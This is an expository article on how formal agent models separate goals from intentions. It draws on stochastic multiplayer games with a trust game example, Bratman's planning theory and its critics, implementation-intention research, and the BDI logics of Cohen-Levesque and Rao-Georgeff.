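# Goals and intentions as separate parts of formal agent models, and how they determine behaviour

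## Agents, strategies and a simple game of trust

A formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of something that acts, such as a person, a firm or a robot. It is precise enough to work out what the agent will do, or at least how likely each action is. Philosophers, economists, logicians and computer scientists all build such models, and many of the models start with what the agent wants. But wants rarely determine behaviour by themselves. Two people may both want a comfortable old age, yet one may put a thousand dollars in a savings account while the other buys shares with it.

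Part of the difficulty, as Kuipers (2022) points out in *Trust and Cooperation*, is that virtually every observed action serves a subgoal within some plan, and that subgoal may be only distantly related to what the agent ultimately wants. Some formal models address this by giving the agent two separate attitudes. A *goal* is a lasting attitude about what the agent wants, and it does not determine what the agent does next. An *intention* is a plan the agent is currently committed to.

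The clearest model of this kind comes from *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019), which extends a 2017 conference paper by Huang and Kwiatkowska. They wanted to reason about trust between people and robots, but their definitions apply to any agent. Citing the philosopher Michael Bratman, among others, they distinguish intentions from goals by commitment. An agent's current intention determines how it acts, and its goals affect its behaviour only by helping to select that intention. The model adds goals and intentions to the stochastic game, an older and simpler object that includes players, moves and chance but no mental states.

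### The trust game

Huang and colleagues use one simple game as an example throughout their paper, taken from a 2016 talk by Kuipers. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. Alice can either withhold her money or invest it with Bob. If she withholds it, both keep what they have. If she invests it, Bob turns the combined 15 dollars into 40 and then decides whether to share. If he shares, each of them ends with 20 dollars; if he doesn't, he has 40 and Alice has nothing. They play only once. Each cell in the table gives Alice's final amount, then Bob's.

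| | Bob shares | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests | 20, 20 | 0, 40 |
| Alice withholds | 10, 5 | 10, 5 |

Suppose each of them cares only about their own money, and Alice knows this about Bob. Bob's decision matters only if Alice has already invested, and at that point he is choosing between 20 dollars and 40, so he keeps. Alice expects this, so she is choosing between 0 dollars if she invests and 10 if she withholds, and she withholds. They finish with 15 dollars between them when they could have had 40.

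The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) defines as a combination of strategies where each player's strategy is a best response to what the others do. If Alice withholds and Bob plans to keep, Alice would lose 10 dollars by switching to investing, and Bob would gain nothing by switching to sharing because he never gets to move. Alice withholds in every equilibrium of this game, even if the players can randomise. If there were any chance that she invested, Bob would do strictly better by keeping for certain, and Alice would then do strictly better by withholding.

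Let *p* be the probability that Bob shares. Investing is worth 20*p* dollars to Alice on average and withholding is worth 10, so if she wants money she should invest whenever *p* is above one half. Her goal alone doesn't determine her choice, because she also needs a forecast of Bob's behaviour. The prediction gets that forecast from the assumption of pure self-interest, which sets *p* to zero.

Real people do not behave as though *p* were zero. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) describes a closely related experiment with anonymous partners who met only once, so neither reputation nor fear of punishment could explain generosity. Both players started with 10 dollars. The sender could pass on any part of this, the experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the receiver could return as much as they liked. If everyone were self-interested, senders would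 pass on nothing. According to EconPort's summary of the paper, 30 of the 32 senders passed on something, and the average was 5.16 dollars. Of the 28 receivers whose partner had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. On average, senders ended up about 50 cents worse off than if they had sent nothing.

This experiment was small, but Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. They found that the amount people send depends on details such as whether payment is random and whether the partner is simulated. These participants could also choose how much to send, whereas Alice must invest everything or nothing. So the experiments are good evidence against the prediction from pure self-interest, but they do not show how often a real Alice would invest.

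One repair is to count more than money among the players' wants. Kuipers argued in his talk that a sum of money is too simple a payoff for this game, and Huang and colleagues give an example in which Bob also gains 5 for winning Alice's trust by sharing and loses 20 for forfeiting it by keeping. Sharing is now worth 25 to Bob and keeping is worth 20, so he shares, and Alice does best to invest. (Withholding and keeping is still an equilibrium in the narrow sense, because Bob never has to act on his plan, but he would no longer keep the money if Alice did invest.) The repair works only because the two adjustments add up to more than the 20 dollars Bob gives up by sharing, and the rules of the game don't determine how large the adjustments should be.

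A modeller can also leave the payoffs unchanged and describe how the agents behave. Huang and colleagues do this in their formal version of the game, which has no payoffs.

### Stochastic multiplayer games

Stochastic games go back to Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*. In his setting, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* describes it, players choose actions simultaneously and independently in each round for a reward, and the current state together with the chosen actions fixes the probabilities of the next state. Huang and colleagues drop the rewards and keep the rest. They describe a stochastic multiplayer game by a tuple, which is an ordered list, here with six components:

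$$\mathcal{M} = (Ags,\ S,\ S_{\mathrm{init}},\ \{Act_A\}_{A \in Ags},\ T,\ L)$$

In words, the components are these:

- $Ags$ is the finite set of agents, here Alice and Bob.
- $S$ is a finite set of states. A state is a description of the whole situation at one moment, and $S_{\text{init}}$ contains the states in which play can start.
- $Act_A$ is the finite set of actions that belong to agent $A$. A joint action $a$ consists of one action for every agent, and $Act$ is the set of all joint actions.
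- $T$ is the transition function. Given a state $s$ and a joint action $a$, it yields a probability for each possible next state, and $T(s,a)(s')$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. It has no value for joint actions that are impossible in $s$.
- $L$ attaches to each state the simple statements that are true there, for instance that Alice is richer than Bob.

Agents in such a game move at the same time. Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider this a more realistic model of concurrent agents, since each must choose without knowing what the others are doing. Turn-based games are a special case in which agents waiting for their turn take a silent action, written $\bot$, that does nothing.

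The trust game has five states and starts in $s_0$. If Alice withholds, the game ends in $s_1$. If she invests, it moves to $s_2$, and then ends in $s_3$ if Bob keeps the money or in $s_4$ if he shares it. Alice's move is the joint action (invest, $\bot$) or (withhold, $\bot$), and Bob's is ($\bot$, keep) or ($\bot$, share). The model represents the dollar amounts only through labels, such as the statement in $s_3$ that Bob is richer than Alice.

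Every transition in this example happens with probability 1, but transitions can also be random. If Bob's venture failed one time in five, $T$ would lead from Alice's investment to $s_2$ with probability 0.8 and to a new state, in which the money is gone, with probability 0.2. This randomness is separate from any randomness in how the agents choose.

### Histories and action strategies

The tuple specifies what the agents can do and what would follow, but not what they will do, so the model also needs a rule of behaviour for each agent. A *history* is the finite sequence of states passed through so far. An *action strategy* $\sigma_A$ for agent $A$ gives the probability $\sigma_A(h)(x)$ that $A$ takes each available action $x$ after each history $h$. A *pure strategy* is an action strategy that always puts probability 1 on a single action. These definitions are standard, and *Equilibria in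 Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives essentially the same ones for games in which a single player moves at each state.

A strategy takes the whole history as input, not only the current state, because an agent's choice can depend on what happened earlier. Suppose Alice and Bob play repeatedly, and Alice invests until the first time Bob keeps the money, then never invests again. Every round starts in the same state, so a rule that used only the current state could not express her policy. In the single-round game the distinction makes no difference, because only one history leads to each state.

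Huang and colleagues equip the players with four strategies, two for each:

| Strategy | What the player does |
|---|---|
| Alice passive | invests with probability 0.3, withholds with probability 0.7 |
| Alice active | invests with probability 0.9, withholds with probability 0.1 |
| Bob shares | shares with probability 1 |
| Bob keeps | keeps with probability 1 |

Bob's two strategies are pure and Alice's are randomised. A game theorist would not recommend either of Alice's strategies. She should always invest if Bob always shares and never invest if he always keeps, so mixing the two actions costs her money in both cases. Her strategies make more sense as descriptions of two ways a person like Alice might behave, which don't assume that she has worked out the best thing to do.

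Given a strategy for each player, we can calculate their average payoffs from the payoff table. For example, if Alice is active and Bob shares, Alice can expect 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19 dollars.

| Strategies | Both end with 20 | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice passive, Bob shares | 0.3 | 13 | 9.5 |
| Alice passive, Bob keeps | 0 | 7 | 15.5 |
| Alice active, Bob shares | 0.9 | 19 | 18.5 |
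| Alice active, Bob keeps | 0 | 1 | 36.5 |

Alice has the same 10 dollars and the same liking for money in every row, but she can expect anything from 1 to 19 dollars depending on which pair of strategies the players use. The rules of the game do not determine which pair that is.

### What remains when every choice is fixed

If we fix Alice's strategy and leave Bob free, Bob faces a single-agent decision problem in a world that involves some chance and now includes Alice. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process. If we fix Bob's strategy too, no decisions remain, and the game becomes a *Markov chain*, a process that moves from state to state with known probabilities. In *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (2011), a Markov chain is a game in which each player has exactly one move available in every state, so "the players do not matter".

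A strategy may depend on everything that has happened, but the next step of a Markov chain may depend only on its current state. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2011) solves this in the usual way, by using whole histories as the states of the chain. If the strategies depend only on the current state, the chain can use the original states of the game, as in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025).

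Once all the strategies are in place, every history has a definite probability. Write $\sigma$ for the strategies of all the agents together, and $\sigma(h)(a)$ for the probability that they jointly produce the joint action $a$ after history $h$. Since the agents choose independently, this is the product of their separate probabilities. Then

$$\Pr\nolimits_\sigma(s_0 s_1 \dots s_n) = \prod_{k=0}^{n-1}\ \sum_{a \in Act} \sigma(s_0 \dots s_k)(a)\cdot T(s_k,a)(s_{k+1}).$$

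For each step, the formula multiplies the probability that the agents choose a joint action by the probability that this joint action leads to the next state, and sums these products over all joint actions. It then multiplies the sums for all the steps together. For an active Alice and a Bob who shares, the history $s_0 s_2 s_4$ has probability (0.9 × 1) × (1 × 1) = 0.9.

### What each agent can see

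The calculation so far requires knowing every strategy, and the players usually know less. Huang and colleagues represent this by giving each agent $A$ a set of observations $O_A$ and a function $obs_A$ that assigns one observation to each state. If two states have the same observation for Bob, he cannot tell them apart. He sees a history as the corresponding sequence of observations, and Huang and colleagues assume that he remembers this sequence perfectly, including its length. Under this *partial observation*, an agent has to base its decisions on everything it has observed so far, because its present observation may not reveal which state it is in.

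Both players can observe the full state of the five-state trust game, because the states differ only in the players' last actions and each player sees the other's. But when Alice hands over her 10 dollars, Bob can't tell which strategy she is following, since the passive strategy invests with probability 0.3 and the active one with probability 0.9. Huang and colleagues include this uncertainty in the game by expanding the states to record what each agent has in mind, which only that agent can observe.

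## What distinguishes an intention from a goal

The expanded states of the trust game record each agent's goals and intention. Huang and colleagues take the difference between the two partly from Michael Bratman, whose influential 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* treats intentions as plans. Bratman argued that an intention is a separate state of mind, rather than a combination of desires and beliefs as many philosophers had thought, because intentions do four things that desires need not do.

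### Bratman's argument

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) starts from the fact that people plan ahead. Someone who intends to start her car this evening isn't doing anything about it yet, so her intention can't be part of the action. Bratman thinks these *future-directed* intentions are the best starting point for understanding what an intention is.

An intention settles what to do, which even a person's strongest desire can leave open. Bratman (1987) imagines that he wants to go to Tanner, a library, at noon more than he wants anything else. At noon he might still be wondering whether to take the afternoon off and go to a concert. If he *intended* to go to Tanner, he would have stopped wondering, and at noon he would set off. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, takes up this example as a challenge to his view that an intention is nothing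 more than a suitably placed desire and belief.

Intentions also resist reconsideration. A person who intends to go to the Tanner library tends not to think about the matter again unless they learn something relevant, such as that the library is closed. A desire need not have this inertia, so someone who merely wants to go can keep weighing the library against the concert.

Someone who intends to do something also has to work out how to do it. If Bratman intends to take a bus to the library, he has to find out which bus, and he reasons from the general intention and the timetable to an intention to take a particular one. Plans usually start out incomplete, and people fill them in as they go. Bratman adds that someone who intends an end, and believes that she must intend a certain means to achieve it, should either intend the means or give up the end. Someone who only wants to see Japan is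 under no similar pressure to look up flights.

Lastly, an intention rules out options that conflict with it. Bratman calls a person's intentions *strongly consistent* if she could combine them all into one plan and carry out the whole plan in a world where her beliefs are true. She can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today while knowing she can't do both, but it would be irrational for her to intend both.

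Goals are like desires in all four respects, so if Bratman is right, no goal amounts to an intention, however much it matters to the agent. Two of the four premises describe how people with intentions tend to think and act: they settle a question and resist reconsidering it. The other two, about means and consistency, are standards that people can break. A person can intend two incompatible things, but doing so is a mistake, whereas only wanting both is not.

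### Whether limited agents need commitment

Bratman also claims that creatures like us need commitments. This claim could be false even if he has described commitment correctly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three advantages of deciding in advance. An agent can make up its mind before it is in a situation where it would think badly or have no time to think. It can also carry out long projects, which require it to coordinate with its own future self, and it can coordinate with other people. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, connect these advantages to the limits on an agent's computation. Classical decision theory assumes an ideal agent who can consider every alternative before choosing, but a real agent may be unable to list its options, and the world changes while it thinks. Its existing intentions give it specific problems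 to work on and remove conflicting options from consideration. Yaffe (2022), in *What is an intention?*, similarly describes the rules that govern intentions as a way to avoid wasting effort on questions we have already answered.

Only part of Bratman's account of intention depends on the agent's limits. An agent that could think instantly and effortlessly would lose little by constantly reconsidering its intentions, so it would have much less reason to resist doing so. But it would still face ties. Bratman points out that people sometimes settle on one of several options they find equally attractive, and more thought would not break such a tie. Other people would also still need to know what the agent was going to do. An agent's limits are therefore a good reason for it to resist reconsideration, but they give weaker support to the rest of Bratman's account. How strongly an agent should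 resist reconsideration is partly an empirical question, which researchers have studied in experiments with simulated agents.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a dilemma about sticking to plans. Suppose that sticking to plans pays off in general, but that one plan was a mistake from the start. If the general benefit gives the agent a reason to carry out this plan, then a bad decision has created a reason to act on it. If it doesn't, the agent has good reason to keep up a habit that will sometimes make it act irrationally. Bratman accepted something like the second option in 1987. He later argued that consistent and coherent plans are valuable for more than their results, because they allow a person to govern her own life. Philosophers still disagree about whether this argument works. The dispute is about whether agents *ought* to stick to their intentions, so a model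 that only describes how agents behave can leave it open.

### Cases near the line

Suppose Alice wants to go to a concert on Friday evening but also wants to have dinner with her sister then. She decides on the concert, so she looks for a ticket and tells her sister she can't come. She may still want the dinner as much as before. Her decision has given her a new intention without changing her wants. A model with a single list of wants would have no obvious place to record that intention.

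A man who has wanted to learn Portuguese for twenty years, but has never chosen a course or kept an evening free, has a goal without an intention. He lacks the intention because he hasn't decided to learn it. Someone can have an intention before doing anything about it. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book yet. Because she has decided to write the review, she would turn down work that left her no time for it, and sooner or later she has to ask herself when she will read the book.

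Sinhababu gives an example that falls between an intention and a goal. A student fervently intends to do something, someday, to reduce global poverty, but he knows too little about his future to say what. His intention is so vague that it gives him few definite problems to solve and rules out almost nothing, so it is hard to distinguish from a goal by Bratman's tests.

The best-known case is Bratman's, in which an ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, steering a missile towards a target in each. Both games are difficult, and she doubts that she will hit either target. There is a reward for hitting either one. The machines shut down if both missiles are about to strike at once, so she knows she can't hit both targets, but she plays both games anyway.

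Playing both games can be sensible. Suppose each missile has a 30% chance of being on course, independently of the other. Playing one game gives her a 30% chance of the reward, while playing both gives her 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, even allowing for the 9% chance of a shutdown. In this simple version, playing both is better whenever each missile's chance of being on course is below one half.

Suppose she then hits target 1 through skill, in the way she was trying to. Bratman thinks she hit it intentionally. According to what he calls the *Simple View*, nobody does something intentionally without intending to do it, so she must have intended to hit target 1. Her attitude to target 2 was the same, so she must have intended to hit that as well. But she knew she couldn't hit both, so having both intentions would have made her irrational, which she plainly wasn't. Bratman concludes that she intended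 to hit neither target and that the Simple View is false. Perhaps she intended to try for each.

If he is right, actively pursuing a goal doesn't make it an intention. The player aims at one target with each hand, yet she intends to hit neither. In Huang and colleagues' terms, we could say she has two incompatible goals and a single intention, to play both games, which she carries out with a single strategy.

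Not everyone accepts the argument. One could say that the only thing she did intentionally was hit *one of the two targets*, not the particular target she hit. Bratman answers that each target separately guided her attempt to hit it, and that she stopped because she saw that she had hit that target. Others accept that she has both intentions and relax the demand for consistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hugh McCann objected in 1991 that Bratman's solution multiplies intention-like states, and a natural alternative is that other considerations can outweigh consistency. Some philosophers suggest that she has two *partial* intentions, by analogy with partial beliefs. *Consistency Among Intentions and the ‘Simple View’* rejects Bratman's well-known argument against the Simple View but agrees that the view is false.

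Bratman responds to the idea of outweighing by arguing that she gets the full benefit from *trying* for both targets, so she gains nothing by also intending to hit both. This seems right, but it assumes that trying to hit a target is different from intending to hit it. The argument also takes the demand for consistency as a premise, so anyone who doubts that demand has little reason to find the case convincing.

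### Intention as desire plus belief

The view that Bratman opposed still has defenders. On Sinhababu's version, a person intends that something happen if three conditions hold:

1. She desires it.
2. She believes that some situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make the desired thing more likely.
3. If she believed that the situation had arrived, the desire and the belief would make her start behaving in that way, without any further practical reasoning.

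Sinhababu calls the push towards an action *motivational force*. It equals the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the action raises the probability of satisfying that desire. If a desire has strength 10, and taking the bus raises the chance of satisfying it by 0.6, the force in favour of taking the bus is 6. An opposing force of 6 or more would prevent the action, so there would be no intention.

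Sinhababu answers Bratman point by point. He says that a desire alone may leave open the question of going to Tanner, but that a desire together with the right belief about means is enough to make someone act. This reply depends heavily on the third condition, that the person has finished deliberating. A man who is still wondering about the concert at noon needs to reason more before he acts, so on Sinhababu's account he doesn't have an intention yet. That is the right result, but Sinhababu gets it by including in his definition much of what Bratman meant by settling a question.

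Sinhababu thinks the stability of intentions needs little explanation, since people don't usually reconsider their beliefs either unless something prompts them to. He also gives an example in which someone abandons an intention without learning anything new. Susie intends to break up with Robert, and knows exactly how he will plead with her and how he will look. When it happens, she changes her mind because the sight of him strengthens her desire to stay. If intentions consist of desires, we should expect them to be only as stable as those desires. Bratman could reply that intentions tend to resist reconsideration but don't always do so.

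Michael Ridge had defended the desire-belief view by adding a further desire, to stop deliberating. Sinhababu rejects this addition because desires direct our attention. A person with Ridge's extra desire would keep checking her own thoughts for deliberation, which people who have made up their minds don't usually do. Sinhababu uses the same fact about attention to explain why intentions lead to reasoning about means. For example, a desire to go to Tanner makes a person notice the buses that go there.

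The hardest feature of intentions for Sinhababu to explain is that they rule out conflicting ones. He attributes this to beliefs about the future. Someone who believes he will be at Tanner at noon can't seriously plan to be elsewhere then, just as someone who believes he won't be Pope can't plan to issue a papal bull. But a case in Bratman's 1984 paper poses a problem for this explanation. Bratman intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home, but he doesn't believe he will, because he knows how absent-minded he gets on his bicycle. His intention still seems to count against agreeing to meet someone across town at that time, even though he lacks the belief that Sinhababu relies on to explain the conflict.

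The two theories also seem to disagree about the video games. Sinhababu's second condition requires only that the behaviour make the result more likely, so a basketball player who takes a desperate shot from behind half-court intends to score. By the same standard, the video-game player intends to hit target 1 and intends to hit target 2. She can have both intentions without conflicting beliefs because she doesn't believe that she will hit either target.

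A formal model can list intentions separately without taking Bratman's side. Sinhababu is describing human psychology, and he grants that we could build artificial intelligences whose intentions don't consist of desires and beliefs. Even for humans, a modeller might want to record which of an agent's desires is currently poised to produce action.

A formal model with separate goals and intentions treats intending as a state of the agent, but some philosophers deny that it is one. On a view that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, someone who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is already in the process of visiting it, even if she has barely begun. *Disjunctivism about Intending* argues against the view that intending is a plan-like state, which it describes as overwhelmingly predominant in philosophy.

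### Four contrasts

Goals and intentions typically differ in several ways, so a typical difference is easy to mistake for the defining one. Huang and colleagues think of goals as abstract, with selflessness and risk-taking as examples, and as usually static and independent of external factors. They think of intentions as more concrete, and as changing with the agent's goals and its beliefs about other agents' goals and intentions. Goals also seem long-term and intentions short-term. Commitment is a fourth contrast, and examples show that the four do not always occur together.

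| Attitude | Time ahead | Stability | Content | Committed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intending to pay off a mortgage over ten years by monthly payments | long | stable | concrete | yes |
| Intending to do something, someday, about global poverty | long | stable | abstract | yes |
| Intending to order vodka, and a moment later tequila | short | changing | concrete | yes |
| Wanting for years to own the house on the corner, with no plan to buy it | long | stable | concrete | no |
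| Feeling a passing wish to do something adventurous this afternoon | short | changing | abstract | no |

The ten-year intention and the wish for the house differ only in the last column. The three intentions differ from one another in time horizon, stability and detail. The order at the bar, another of Sinhababu's examples, is awkward for Bratman's view that intentions resist reconsideration. This intention changes several times on the way to the bar, so commitment seems to come in degrees.

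Huang and colleagues take commitment as the defining contrast of the four, and their definitions match part of Bratman's theory. An agent's goals can be inconsistent, but it has only one intention at a time, so its intentions can't clash. The definitions leave out much of what interested Bratman, who wanted to explain how people fit many intentions together over months and years. They also let an agent revise its intention before every action. Commitment in this model mainly means that the current intention controls what the agent does.

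### Gollwitzer's if-then plans

Huang and colleagues also cite the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, who distinguishes two kinds of intention. A *goal intention* has the form "I intend to reach Z", while an *implementation intention* specifies in advance when, where and how to act, in the form "if situation Y arises, I will do X". Psychologists in this tradition also separate a goal from an intention to reach it. *Does Forming Implementation Intentions Help People with Mental Health Problems* defines a goal as a mental representation of a desired outcome, and a goal intention as an instruction to oneself to act towards that outcome.

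Someone who intends to finish a manuscript has a goal intention. If she also decides that whenever she sits down at her desk she will open the draft and continue writing, she has an implementation intention. Both are intentions by Bratman's standard because she has committed herself to both. The if-then plan is closer to an action strategy, but it covers only one kind of situation.

The main evidence comes from a 2006 meta-analysis by Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*. They pooled 94 independent tests, with more than 8,000 participants, of whether people are more likely to achieve what they intend if they also form an if-then plan. The average effect was *d* = 0.65, where *d* is the difference between the average results with and without a plan, divided by the standard deviation of individual results. If results follow a bell curve with the same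 spread in both groups, the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one.

A newer meta-analysis of 642 independent tests found that planning affected people's thoughts, feelings and behaviour, with effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.66. At the lower end, the average person with a plan does better than about 61% of people without one. The effects were larger when the plan had an if-then form, when people rehearsed it and when they were highly motivated to reach the goal.

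These studies test what a specific plan adds to a goal intention, so of the four contrasts, they bear on the one between abstract and concrete intentions. People who are equally committed to the same outcome can behave differently because only some have decided when and how to act. The studies don't test Bratman's distinction, because they don't compare people who merely want something with people who have committed to it.

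## How earlier logics of agency relate the two attitudes

Around 1990, logicians began to formalize Bratman's theory. They typically took belief and goal as basic notions, but *Intention is commitment with expectation* points out that they treated intention very differently. Some took it as a third basic notion, while others defined it in terms of the rest. If such a definition is right, two agents with the same beliefs, goals and actions throughout their lives must also have the same intentions, whereas their intentions can differ if intention is basic.

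### Intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, define an intention as a goal that the agent keeps for long enough and expects to achieve by acting. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics* (short for belief, desire and intention), give a slightly simplified version of the definition. They call it surprising to define intention this way, because Bratman had argued so strongly that intentions can't be reduced to other attitudes.

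The definition uses *possible worlds*. For Cohen and Levesque, each world is a single line of events that continues into the future. An agent who isn't sure how things are, or how they will turn out, considers several worlds possible, and she believes whatever is true in all of them. She selects some of these worlds and *prefers* whatever is true in all the selected ones. Because she considers all the selected worlds possible, she prefers, in this unusual sense, everything she believes, including that she will die one day.

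Take a patient who wants a filling, and let $\varphi$ be the statement that she has one. Write $\mathrm{F}\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ is true now or later", $\mathrm{G}\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ is true from now on", and $\mathrm{U}$ for "until". She has an *achievement goal* if she prefers that she will have a filling at some point and believes that she doesn't have one yet:

$$\mathrm{AGoal}\,\varphi \;=\; \mathrm{Pref}\,\mathrm{F}\varphi \,\wedge\, \mathrm{Bel}\,\neg\varphi$$

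She has a *persistent goal* if she will also keep this achievement goal until she believes either that she has a filling or that she will never have one:

$$\mathrm{PGoal}\,\varphi \;=\; \mathrm{AGoal}\,\varphi \,\wedge\, \big(\mathrm{AGoal}\,\varphi \;\mathrm{U}\; (\mathrm{Bel}\,\varphi \vee \mathrm{Bel}\,\mathrm{G}\neg\varphi)\big)$$

Finally, she *intends* to have a filling if this is a persistent goal and she believes that some action of hers will bring it about. Here $\mathrm{Happ}_\alpha\varphi$ means that she is about to do $\alpha$ and that $\varphi$ will be true afterwards:

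$$\mathrm{Intend}\,\varphi \;=\; \mathrm{PGoal}\,\varphi \,\wedge\, \mathrm{Bel}\,\mathrm{F}\,\exists\alpha\,\mathrm{Happ}_\alpha\varphi$$

On this version, she may drop the goal only when she thinks she has achieved it or that it is out of reach. Cohen and Levesque call such an agent *fanatically* committed. Their original definition also lets her drop the goal when some further, unspecified condition holds. Meyer and colleagues give an example of why this might be useful. A student comes back to his dormitory late at night without a key and plans to climb over the wall, but another student arrives and opens the door. He hasn't climbed the wall, and he still could, but he no longer has any reason to. The extra condition lets him drop the goal, but if it can be anything, such as "I don't feel like it any more", the definition requires very little persistence.

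The definition also makes an agent's present intentions depend on what she does later. Suppose the patient makes an appointment on Monday, fully meaning to keep it, and on Thursday abandons the idea on a whim. Under the two-condition version, she never had a persistent goal, so on Monday she didn't intend to get a filling. It seems more natural to say she did intend it and then changed her mind.

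### The pain of the filling

Cohen and Levesque wanted their definition to separate what people intend from what they merely expect as a side effect. The patient may be sure the filling will hurt, but she doesn't intend to be in pain. If she did, by Bratman's account she ought to look for ways to bring the pain about and turn down an anaesthetic because it conflicts with her plans.

The definition does avoid this result in some cases. Suppose the patient hears next week about an excellent anaesthetic. She stops expecting pain, so she no longer prefers it even in the odd sense, though she still wants the filling. She has lost the achievement goal of being in pain without believing either that she is in pain or that she never will be, so the goal was not persistent and she never intended the pain.

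But this depends on a change in her beliefs. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that the problem remains for an agent who always believes that the side effect will occur. We can check this with the definitions. Suppose the patient is certain, right up to the moment she has the filling, that fillings hurt. She has a filling in every world she prefers, and every such world contains pain, so she prefers that she will be in pain at some point. She isn't in pain yet, so pain is an achievement goal. It lasts until the drilling starts, when she believes she is in pain, and she expects to bring it about by going to the dentist. She meets every condition for intending to be in pain. (A patient who already has toothache escapes on a technicality, because nobody can have an achievement goal that she believes she has already met.)

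So the definition gives the right answer for a patient who will change her mind about fillings but not for one who won't, even though a future change of mind shouldn't affect what a patient intends now.

### Other objections to the definition

In *Formal Methods in DAI*, Singh, Rao and Georgeff (1999) criticise Cohen and Levesque's theory for making persistence enough for success, which they call a major conceptual weakness. Someone can persist for years in trying to open a safe, and be physically able to dial every combination, without knowing the right one. Singh and colleagues think a theory should represent separately whether an agent knows how to do what she intends, so they add a notion of know-how.

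Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin raised a different problem, which Meyer and colleagues explain with an example. A general sends a message to another general and believes he will never find out whether it arrived. By Cohen and Levesque's definition, he can still have the achievement goal that it arrives. Herzig and Longin therefore propose that the agent's goal should be to *believe* that the message has arrived. The general thinks he will never believe this, so he can't have that goal. Their proposal fits agents who need to know when to stop, but it excludes some ordinary goals. A woman who writes a will wants her niece to have her house after she dies, and she knows she won't be alive to believe that it has happened.

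Other logicians changed the link between the goal and the action. David Sadek and Philippe Bretier allow an agent to intend something that another agent will finish, as long as her own action sets it off. Their definition therefore covers a patient who intends to have a tooth drilled by a dentist. They also discuss a much stronger definition, under which an agent who intends an outcome is committed to every means of achieving it. Critics objected that an agent who intended to get to Paris would then have to steal a car if a train strike left no other way to get there.

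Meyer and colleagues think the main omission from Cohen and Levesque's logic is an account of how people fill in incomplete plans. It can describe an intention to visit Paris in the spring and a later intention to take the 7 o'clock train there, but not the process that leads from one to the other.

### Intention as a third basic attitude

Rao and Georgeff leave intention undefined. They give the agent three separate sets of possible worlds, for her beliefs, goals and intentions, and add rules that link the sets.

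Their worlds also differ in being *time trees*, each with one past and a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. A patient who can go to the dentist or stay at home has a branch for each. If she doesn't know whether her tooth is decayed, she considers at least two trees possible, one in which it is and one in which it isn't. Branches within a tree therefore represent her choices, and differences between trees represent what she doesn't know. In an economist's decision tree, the branches at a decision node correspond to branches within a world, and the branches at a chance node correspond to different worlds.

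We can cut branches off a tree to get a *sub-world*, which contains fewer options but is otherwise the same. Rao and Georgeff require that every tree the agent considers possible has at least one of her goal trees as a sub-world, and that every goal tree has at least one of her intention trees as a sub-world. The agent first narrows her options to the ones she wants, then to the ones among those that she commits to.

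Under Rao and Georgeff's requirements, an agent who intends that some outcome be possible, meaning that it occurs on at least one branch, also has this as a goal and believes that it is possible. She needn't believe that it will happen. She can also believe that something is inevitable without wanting or intending it. Cohen and Levesque's rule instead goes from belief to preference, so an agent who believes she will die must prefer to die.

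The logic can do this because each tree the patient considers possible needs a matching goal tree, but she can also have goal trees that match nothing she considers possible. If one of these contains a filling without pain, then pain isn't in all her goal trees, so it isn't a goal. For the same reason, she needn't intend it. This holds however firmly and permanently she believes that fillings hurt. She can still use that belief in planning, for instance by taking a painkiller with her.

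This solves the problem that Cohen and Levesque left open. However, the logic merely allows the patient's goals to extend to painless fillings that she believes can't happen, without explaining why they do. A milder form of the problem also remains, because an agent intends every logical truth and every logical consequence of what she intends. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this problem, which most logics based on possible worlds share.

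Branching time also helps with a puzzle about Little Nell, a girl in mortal danger. Her rescuer intends to save her and trusts his plan, so he believes that she will be safe. He then concludes that he has no reason to save her, so he drops the intention. This reasoning is hard to block if every world has only one future. If futures branch, he can believe that Nell will be safe on the branches where he carries out his plan while recognising that she may die on others.

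### Three rules of commitment

Nothing so far prevents an agent from changing her intentions every minute. Rao and Georgeff handle commitment separately, with rules about how long an agent keeps an intention. They describe three kinds of agent:

- A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until she believes she has achieved it.
- A *single-minded* agent keeps it until she believes she has achieved it or no longer believes it is possible.
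- An *open-minded* agent keeps it until she believes she has achieved it or it is no longer one of her goals.

Suppose the woman who wanted the house on the corner finally decides to buy it. What she does next depends on her rule.

| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nicer house comes up for sale | keeps trying to buy the corner house | keeps trying to buy the corner house | may switch to the nicer house |
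| She hears that the corner house has burned down | keeps trying to buy it | gives up | gives up |
| She believes that she owns it | may stop | may stop | may stop |

The open-minded buyer gives up after the fire even though her rule mentions only goals. In this logic an agent can't have a goal that she believes is unachievable, so when she accepts the news she loses the goal and therefore the intention.

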